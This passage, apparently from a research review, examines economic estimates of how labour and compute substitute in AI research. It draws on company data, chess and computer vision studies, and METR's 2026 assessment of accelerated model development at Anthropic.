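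Researchers can also save compute by stopping failing runs early. Suppose 80% of experiments fail, and someone watching closely can recognise each failure a quarter of the way through. The average experiment then needs only 40% of its planned compute (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), so the same chips can run 2.5 times as many experiments. AI systems doing research could watch every run constantly, which people can't. Stopping early risks discarding ideas that start slowly but later overtake the alternatives.

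Small runs save the most compute if their results hold at larger scale. A team with 100 ideas could test all of them at a thousandth of full scale, the best ten at a hundredth and the best one at a tenth. Each round would use 10% of the compute for one full run, so the whole search would use 30%, whereas testing every idea at full scale would take 100 full runs. Small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, so abundant labour would allow many more of them. Researchers need skill to choose the smallest scale that still gives useful information and to judge whether a trend will continue.

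Some work needs no large training runs. Researchers can improve the instructions they give a finished model, or its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular purpose, takes little compute and is limited more by talent. Another would have most of the AI copies write training data, working in groups that produce better output than any single copy. This saves experiment compute but uses a lot of inference compute. In the interviews, the copies had their own chips, but a real company would have to divert chips from other uses.

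Most of these savings have a limit. Once a team runs only good experiments and stops each one as early as it can, more labour won't get much more out of the same chips. A company that gained 2.8-fold from better choices and 2.5-fold from early stopping would learn seven times as much from each chip. That would raise its ceiling sevenfold, but its chips would still limit its progress. Finding kinds of experiment that need less compute could raise the ceiling further, though nobody knows how many such methods remain.

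### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

More or better researchers may also struggle to replace the compute used for training itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found experimentally that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training runs grew from 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 operations. Ho explains in Epoch AI's review that the total gain is more than 20,000-fold if the trend continues to 10^23 operations.

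Most of that gain comes from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer and from better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it learns from. The other innovations in the comparison add little, and their benefits don't grow with scale.

The two measurements imply that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as training compute to the power of 0.42. If training compute rises fivefold a year, the advantage almost doubles each year without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.23-fold growth a year, though their figure covers several innovations. If training compute stopped growing, this source of progress would stop too, and researchers would have to find new improvements to keep up the previous pace.

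Researchers may not need huge experiments to discover such innovations. The Transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient in the smallest of these comparisons, so a team could have seen from a few small runs of different sizes that it was promising and that its advantage was growing. Ideas that do worse than existing methods at small scale but better at large scale are harder to discover. A team that tests 100 ideas at a thousandth of full scale would discard any such ideas in the first round. Nobody knows how common they are, since researchers rarely scale up an idea that has failed a small test.

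There is good reason to doubt the 20,000-fold figure, because it depends on extending the trend by five or more orders of magnitude. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and less than 10^17 for the LSTM. If the exponent fell from 0.42 to 0.3 above the largest scale quoted here, the Transformer's advantage at 10^23 operations would be about 2,400-fold instead of 14,000-fold. According to Ho, a shortage of compute kept the project's experiments small.

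Gundlach and colleagues also took their estimate of gains in data quality from earlier studies, and they left out improvements made after the initial training. Ho's best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year, much higher than 2.23-fold, so other sources probably matter more than scale-dependent designs. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent designs.

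Ho still thinks it would be hard to find large improvements without more training compute, because otherwise people would probably have found them already. This is fairly weak evidence, because training compute has grown so fast that leading companies have had little reason to learn how far they could get without that growth. Better data may offer a way around the limit, unless its benefits also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments didn't test whether they do.

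## What have attempts to estimate the function found?

Many of the values used so far for σ, γ and r are guesses or come from other industries. A few studies have tried to estimate them from data on AI and other software. Some infer σ from how companies adjusted their mix of staff and chips as prices changed. Others estimate the returns to research, r, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

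### What companies' purchases reveal

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at leading AI companies from what the companies buy, because no company publishes a measure of its research output. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will shift towards whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift depends on σ.

Let w be the yearly cost of an employee and p the price of a unit of compute. A company with H employees and experiment compute K pays wH + pK, and tries to make this as small as possible while keeping research effort F the same. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on chips adds as much to F as the last dollar spent on staff. Otherwise the company could save money by moving a dollar from one to the other. In the CES function, the effect on F of one more unit of compute, divided by the effect of one more employee, is

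[γ/(1−γ)] · (K/H)^(−1/σ)

At the cheapest mix this equals p/w, the price of compute relative to wages. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln[γ/(1−γ)]

The last term is constant as long as γ is, so plotting the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices gives a line with slope σ. When wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises 1.4-fold if σ is 0.5, twofold if it is 1 and sixfold if it is 2.58. The method doesn't require a measure of algorithmic efficiency or values for λ and φ. It assumes that companies choose their inputs well and can buy as much as they want at the going price, but the second assumption is doubtful during a chip shortage.

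The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. That makes 25 observations, one per company per year, although the main regressions report 27. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is what each company's cloud provider charged to rent the chips the company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed. Training compute is the total for the models a company released in a year, according to Epoch AI's database. For years without a major release, Whitfill and Wu used the previous year's figure.

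Figures for experiment compute were the hardest to find. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year.

The estimate of σ from these data is 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. The regression compares each company only with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies don't distort the result.

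Trends over time can still distort the estimate. Chips got much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and companies bought far more compute per employee. If they bought more for any other reason, that would look like a response to prices. For example, researchers learned around 2020 how predictably larger training runs improve language models, which may have raised γ. If γ/(1−γ) rose by 1% for every 1% rise in relative wages, the slope would be 2σ, and the true σ would be 1.29. If it rose by 2%, the true σ would be 0.86, and the inputs would be complements.

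### Counting near-frontier experiments

In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, the input is E, the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Since E = x · K/K_train, one such experiment costs p · K_train/x. The same steps as before then lead to

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln K_train + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments would be perfect complements.

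The two results differ because a unit of compute got cheaper relative to staff, while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that compute and staff are substitutes if compute is measured in units, but complements if it is measured in near-frontier experiments.

The second estimate is much weaker than it looks, because the number of experiments never varies in the data. If K is always a third of K_train, E is always x/3. Putting K_train/3 in place of K in the equation and rearranging leaves

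ln H = σ · ln K_train − σ · ln(w/p) + constant

The estimate only measures how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. A value near zero means headcount hardly moved with prices. This could be because researchers and experiments are perfect complements, because companies hire according to how much money they have raised, or because the wage figures are too rough to show a response. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate could be "badly wrong" because they in effect assumed a constant number of experiments. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but that is unsurprising because training compute appears on both sides.

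They do give one argument for the near-frontier version. If the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes drastically. However, experiment compute is a fixed fraction of training compute in these data, so adding training compute would probably change the estimate whichever version was correct.

The one-third ratio is also a problem for the raw-compute version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That makes the remaining compute about nine times as large as the compute for final training runs, when the ratio assumes it is a third as large. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the constant absorbs the error and σ is unaffected. But if the true ratio rose by 1% whenever relative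 wages rose by 1%, the estimate should be 3.58 instead of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with other samples and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
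| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Every figure in the last column depends on the constant number of experiments, so their agreement adds little evidence. The raw-compute results are less stable than the main estimate suggests. From 2020 onwards, a σ of 1 is well within the margin of error. With the different compute prices, labour and compute become slight complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar. A σ of 0.89 would still mean a weak bottleneck, because with equal weights the ceiling on the pace of progress would be more than 300 times today's pace.

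The last row deals with endogeneity, the possibility that something else drives both prices and purchases. If researchers got better at using chips, companies would pay them more and also buy more chips for each one. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the variation in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers can predict, since a single AI company has little influence on those wages. The results barely changed. But if local wages rose steadily while chips got cheaper, this method can't remove the shared trend.

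All versions also treat employees as equally skilled, so even a perfect estimate of σ from these data wouldn't show how well researchers could make up for limited compute by being better or faster.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. Theorists still have to assume a value for σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model that assumes research tasks are complements and includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers.

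### Skill and compute in computer vision

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studies 151 published computer vision models instead of company purchases. The models date from 2012 to 2021 and either classify images or find objects in them. The paper estimates how each model's improvement over earlier ones depended on its computing power and its authors' skill.

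Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Besiroglu and colleagues measured progress by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90%, for example, increases this ratio from 4 to 9. They measured progress from the typical performance of the models researchers were using for comparison at the time.

To measure skill, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers to predict, from the authors' track records, how often other researchers would cite a paper and how prestigious its journal would be. The network condensed all the information about the authors into a single number, which became the measure of skill. For papers outside the training set, this number explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as the usual measures, such as past citations.

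Besiroglu and colleagues then fitted a Cobb-Douglas function, comparing models from the same year so that the researchers behind them all had the same earlier ideas to build on. Across both tasks, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18% more progress, and 1% more skill with 0.28 to 0.30% more. Doubling both would raise progress by 34 to 39%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.42 to 0.47.

Compute's share of the two exponents, which corresponds to γ, ranged from 29% to 44% depending on the task and the version of the model. That range is well above the 3 to 20% that American science and engineering departments typically spend on equipment, but well below the 59 to 87% implied by OpenAI's spending in 2024.

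They also checked whether σ = 1 was a reasonable assumption. If σ were below 1, projects with an unusual balance of skill and compute should do worse than the Cobb-Douglas function predicts. The estimates of σ clustered around 1, and slightly above it for image classification. However, the check uses an approximation that is accurate only when σ is close to 1, so it detects small departures from Cobb-Douglas better than large ones.

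Compute's share is less certain than these results suggest, because the measure of skill has no natural unit and the data don't show which scale is right. If an author team's true skill were the square of the number the network gives it, the exponent on skill would halve and compute's share would rise from about 35% to just over 50%.

A more serious problem is that the compute figures cover only the published model, not the experiments that led to it. Larger models usually score better even without a new idea. The exponent on compute therefore mixes the benefit of training a larger model with the benefit of testing more ideas, and only the second matters for γ.

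### Returns to research in chess and other software

The returns to research, r, are easier to estimate than λ and φ separately. When growth is steady, r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Separating λ and φ is harder when research effort and efficiency rise together. In the American economy, the number of researchers and the level of productivity have risen almost in parallel since 1948. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data about as useful as three years' worth for telling the two exponents apart.

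Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in speed, counting about 100 rating points as one doubling, and measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which would make r about 2.4.

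Fitting the full model to the same data gives an r of only 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and 1 − φ at 0.48. The standard error on r is 0.15, so r could still be 1. Simple division fails here because it assumes that growth is already steady. If the number of tests had stayed constant for ten years, Stockfish would still have improved, and dividing by zero growth in effort would have made r infinite.

Tests of the chess program Stockfish don't have to become much larger as it improves, but experiments near the AI frontier do, and this difference probably matters. The number of Stockfish tests also depends on the supply of ideas and the computers available to check them, so the estimate describes what happens when labour and compute grow together.

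For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing on the subject:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% range | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
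| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error, and efficiency here means how little practice a system needs. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling.

With so little data, Erdil and colleagues started with possible values for r from about 0.03 to 37 and used the growth rates to narrow the range. Most of their estimates end up close to the result of simply dividing one growth rate by the other. In chess, the only field with enough data to check this method, the result was almost three times too high. If the estimate for computer vision were too high by the same factor, the true value would be about 0.5. The figure for SAT solvers is even less certain, because its two-year doubling time comes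 from combining Moore's law with a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives the most weight to chess because its data are the best. Even the chess estimate is far above the 0.25 to 0.32 found for the American economy as a whole, so returns to research effort seem unusually high in software.

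Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, builds on these estimates. It defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This definition gives the same value as the usual one when effort grows at a steady rate.

Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. They then use their judgement to raise the estimates for AI. Improvements made after initial training and methods that make models run faster might double r, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing and researchers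 can't keep running more experiments.

The upward adjustments count more kinds of progress but not the people who produced them. Leaving those people out inflates the adjusted values if their number grew faster than the number of researchers already counted. Work on improving language models after their initial training has probably grown much faster than AI research in general, so the adjusted values may well be too high.

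### Correcting for compute

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the correction for fixed hardware explicit. They used data on OpenAI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with growth rates of 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff. They used a rate of 1.1 for the efficiency of language models.

These rates are in natural logarithms, so the rate of 1.3 for compute means that it grew by a factor of e^1.3, or 3.7, each year. Staff grew 2.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold. Reading the rates as percentages would understate this growth, giving only 2.3-fold for compute and 2.1-fold for efficiency.

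Logarithms make the calculation simple, because in a Cobb-Douglas function the growth of research effort is then a weighted average of the growth of its inputs. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds. This is midway between the 59% implied by OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute and the 75% they got after adjusting for research staff, shares given to employees and other research compute. The result is

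growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

So if a company doubles both its labour and its experiment compute, efficiency eventually almost doubles. If it doubles only its labour, research effort rises by a third of a doubling, and the effective return is 0.32. Dividing by three in the same way lowers the estimate for computer vision from 1.44 to 0.48 and for reinforcement learning from 1.58 to 0.53. All three returns are well below 1, the level a feedback loop driven by AI labour would need in this simple model, though the top of the range for reinforcement learning would still be 1.2.

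The size of the cut depends on compute's share. With a share of 29 to 44%, which Besiroglu and colleagues found, the estimate for computer vision would fall only to between 0.8 and 1.0. With 87%, the top of the range implied by OpenAI's spending, it would fall to 0.19. The correction also assumes that better algorithms don't let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If they do, a threefold cut is too large.

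Using only OpenAI's inputs also biases the estimate, because OpenAI benefits from ideas developed elsewhere, including at universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. If half of the useful research effort came from outside and grew at a rate of 0.6 a year, total effort would have grown at 0.88 a year instead of 1.15, and r would be 1.26 before the correction for compute.

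Cunningham and colleagues use the same method with rounder numbers. They assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The weights hardly matter when the inputs grow at the same rate. This helps because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending, and there are no public data on how much inference compute the companies use for research.

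The growth rate of efficiency affects r much more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for frontier models from 2.5-fold a year, for initial training alone, to Ho's tenfold a year for all software progress. If research effort triples each year, r is 0.83 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Ho's 80% range, from twofold to fiftyfold, would put r between 0.6 and 3.6. These calculations also rely on the assumption of steady growth, which made the estimate of r for chess almost three times too high.

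None of these estimates is firm enough to settle whether σ or r is above 1 in AI research:

| Study | Data | Parameter | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | Four AI companies, 2014–2024 | σ | 2.58 | Other trends can look like a response to prices |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | Same | σ | −0.10 | Number of experiments is constant by assumption |
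| Besiroglu and colleagues | Computer vision models, 2012–2021 | Compute share (γ) | 29–44% | Covers compute for the published model, not for experiments |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Same | σ | About 1 | Approximation works only near 1 |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Stockfish, 2013–2024 | r | 0.83 | A single program, unlike frontier AI |
| Erdil and colleagues, other software | Author counts in four fields | r | 1.08–3.54 | One growth rate per field |
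| Forethought | Earlier estimates and judgement | r | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware | Large adjustments without direct data |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI, 2022–2025 | r | 0.96, or 0.32 for labour alone | Leaves out research done elsewhere |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Published growth rates | r | 1 | Growth of efficiency is very uncertain |

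## How much of one company's speed-up came from AI labour, and how much from compute?

Nearly all the data behind these estimates come from years when people did most of the research themselves. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI now writes almost all the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A sudden rise in labour at a single company could show how much labour matters, but Anthropic's computing power was also growing quickly, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

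### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased Anthropic models), training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

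METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if someone can state it clearly and grade the result. METR's team didn't all agree, and METR wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to separate the effect of labour from that of compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that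 many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### How firm is the doubling?

The evidence that outsiders can see is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that the best scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

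The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also has no natural unit. How many points a model gains by solving harder tasks depends on how much harder those tasks are assumed to be, so a different assumption can make the recent trend steeper or flatter. METR's alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

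When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the true acceleration is closer to 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Including them would then distort the comparison, and 1.9 could still be right.

The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed and that capabilities had jumped once, when Anthropic introduced a more capable family of models called Mythos. Such a jump would raise the measured growth rate for a while without making later progress faster. A reader who redrew METR's chart in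 *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a combination of a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the chart quite well.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the steeper slope may instead come from an improvement in training that OpenAI had made a year earlier. OpenAI's scores also started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason through problems. Nobody credited AI labour with that acceleration, because AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025.

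METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but its reasons are redacted. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80% also refers to a later moment than the 1.9, which is an average over a year in which the causes may have changed, so multiplying the two numbers would not give AI's contribution over the year.

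### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities improve through growth in training compute and through better methods, which Anthropic calls compute multipliers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply the whole increase. Let c be the old growth rate of training compute and s the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, both in logarithms. Total growth was s + c and is now 2(s + c), so efficiency has to grow at 2s + c. That is

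2 + c/s

times its old rate. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, c/s is 0.7 and the result is 2.7. If efficiency had been growing only threefold a year, the result would be 3.5. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, and then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Next comes the step from better methods to labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute have equal exponents. The pace then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Other assumptions from the literature give quite different answers:

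| Assumption | Labour needed for twice the pace | Labour needed for three times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.33 (Ho and Whitfill) | 8× | 27× |
| CES with equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 5.2× | 22× |

Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Growth in staff and compute used to offset the rising difficulty, but faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

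Suppose that λ is 1, φ is 0 and efficiency used to triple every year. After six months at twice that rate, efficiency has tripled, whereas on the old path it would have risen 1.73-fold. Each further percentage gain now takes 1.73 times as much research effort as it would have on the old path. To stay at twice the old pace, the company needs 2 × 1.73 ≈ 3.5 times the effort. If compute stays on its old path, that takes 12 times the labour, rising to 36 times after a full year.

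Cotra estimates that today's figure is about ten times, but warns that it could be much higher or lower. It depends heavily on how long AI has been the main cause of the acceleration, which METR's public findings don't establish.

This tenfold uplift is in speed, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passed in the outside world. Because extra speed helps more than extra staff, Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

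### Can researchers tell how much faster they are?

Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. But the figure comes from informal October polls on Slack, the company's chat system, where staff voted with emoji. According to Brinsa, METR treated it as very loose evidence. The agreement isn't very strong confirmation, since reasonable changes to Cotra's assumptions would have produced an estimate of 4 or 36 times instead of 10.

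People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In METR's note on Anthropic's code output, Thomas Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with AI tools, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The models have also improved greatly since then. METR later found it could no longer run such a trial, because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. That suggests the tools had become useful, but there is no newer trial of the same design to show how far off people's estimates are today.

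Another problem is that people's speed can rise more than the value of their work. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of the work were only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. When AI makes a task quicker, people do more of it, including versions they would never have bothered with before. Kwa gives the example of building a web page to browse the results of agents' work.

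Anthropic's own surveys have drawn criticism too. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In another survey in March, the median employee reported a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four hours for every hour that passes, in meetings as well as in coding. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought that very unlikely.

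Kwa's calculation uses the increase in code written rather than researchers' own impressions of their speed-up. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, an eightfold rise in code makes their total output √8 = 2.8 times as large under Cobb-Douglas. The result hardly changes if code and other work are complements or substitutes, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity of substitution (σ) from 0.5 to 2. If they were strong complements, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so writing eight times as much code would have required an enormous speed-up per hour, which would have freed a lot of time for other work.

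The weak point in this calculation is the eightfold increase in code, which Anthropic writes almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold and researchers' output is about twice the old level. However, the calculation counts only AI's contribution to coding, which could make the result too low. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, well below the 10 or 12 from Cotra and the polls.

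Those figures describe the second quarter of 2026, and better models arrived afterwards. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, gives some idea of the difference a new model can make. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If researchers gained that much on all their work, an uplift of 2.5 would become 4.5. But most research is less clearly defined than speeding up one program, so the average gain was probably smaller.

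### The compute that comes with the labour

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. Karthik Tadepalli disputes this kind of assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test and more code ready to run, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

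With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which Tadepalli uses, the gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/K)^0.55, where L is labour and K is compute. When AI multiplies labour by ten, each extra chip becomes 3.5 times as valuable. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until compute has also risen tenfold, which returns the value of another chip to its original level. Because labour and compute have then risen by the same factor, they account for 55% and 45% of the acceleration, measured in logarithms. Applying these shares to the 80% that METR credits to AI gives 44% for AI labour and 36% for compute.

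METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. Researchers' comments to METR are also consistent with it. One recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Running more experiments takes more compute unless each one gets smaller.

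However, chips don't cost the same however many a company wants. Anthropic has to buy extra ones in a tight market or take them away from training and paying customers. Suppose the cost of one more unit of experiment compute rises by ε per cent for every 1% increase in K. The best response to a rise in labour is then smaller, and labour's share of the combined gain becomes

(0.55 + ε) / (1 + ε)

When ε = 0, labour's share is Tadepalli's 55%. If the cost of the next unit of compute doubles whenever experiment compute doubles, ε is 1 and labour's share is 78%. The share reaches 80% when each doubling makes the next unit 2.4 times as expensive. That is a steep increase, but perhaps not an absurd one for a company that would have to turn away customers to free up compute.

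Anthropic's total compute spending suggests that its experiment compute can't have risen very far above the old trend. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in total spending at about fourfold a year, and spending kept to roughly that rate in the first half of 2026, during the acceleration. Experiment compute could therefore have outgrown its old trend only by taking a larger share of the total. If development already used half of the company's compute, as at OpenAI in 2025, that share could at most double, and only if Anthropic stopped serving customers.

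Experiments are only part of development, so the compute used for them may have been able to grow more than this. But a tenfold rise above trend looks impossible, and even a threefold rise would have required a drastic reallocation of compute. If experiment compute rose 1.5-fold above trend, the extra compute made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

Tadepalli's argument also changes Cotra's result. If compute rises in proportion to labour, the speed-up doesn't have to be squared to find the labour required. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 2 to 3 times as much of both, where Cotra needed 4 to 9 times the labour. In the example of six months at twice the old pace, the company needs 3.5 times the labour and 3.5 times the compute, instead of 12 times the labour alone. An uplift of 3.5 is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's 2.5 and a few months of better models. The public evidence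 can't distinguish a company with 12 times the labour from one with perhaps 5 or 6 times the labour and twice the compute, because both would speed up by about the same amount.

### Why the shares depend on the comparison

Even with perfect data on labour and compute, there would be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a company gets ten times the labour and three times the experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, the extra labour multiplies the pace by 10^0.55 = 3.5 and the extra compute multiplies it by 3^0.45 = 1.6. Together they make progress 5.8 times as fast, a gain of 4.8 times the original pace. How much of the gain is due to AI labour depends on what one imagines in its place:

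| Comparison | Change in pace credited to AI labour | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI labour but no extra compute | from 1 to 3.5 | 53% |
| Divide the gain in logarithms | factor of 3.5 out of 5.8 | 72% |
| Take away AI labour but keep the extra compute | from 5.8 to 1.6 | 87% |
| Assume that without AI the company would not have added the compute | from 5.8 to 1 | 100% |

The shares differ because the two inputs multiply each other's effects. Extra compute helps a company more when it has plenty of labour, so whichever input is counted second gets the credit for their combined effect. The logarithmic split favours neither input, so it is a convenient convention, but it doesn't describe what would happen if one of them disappeared.

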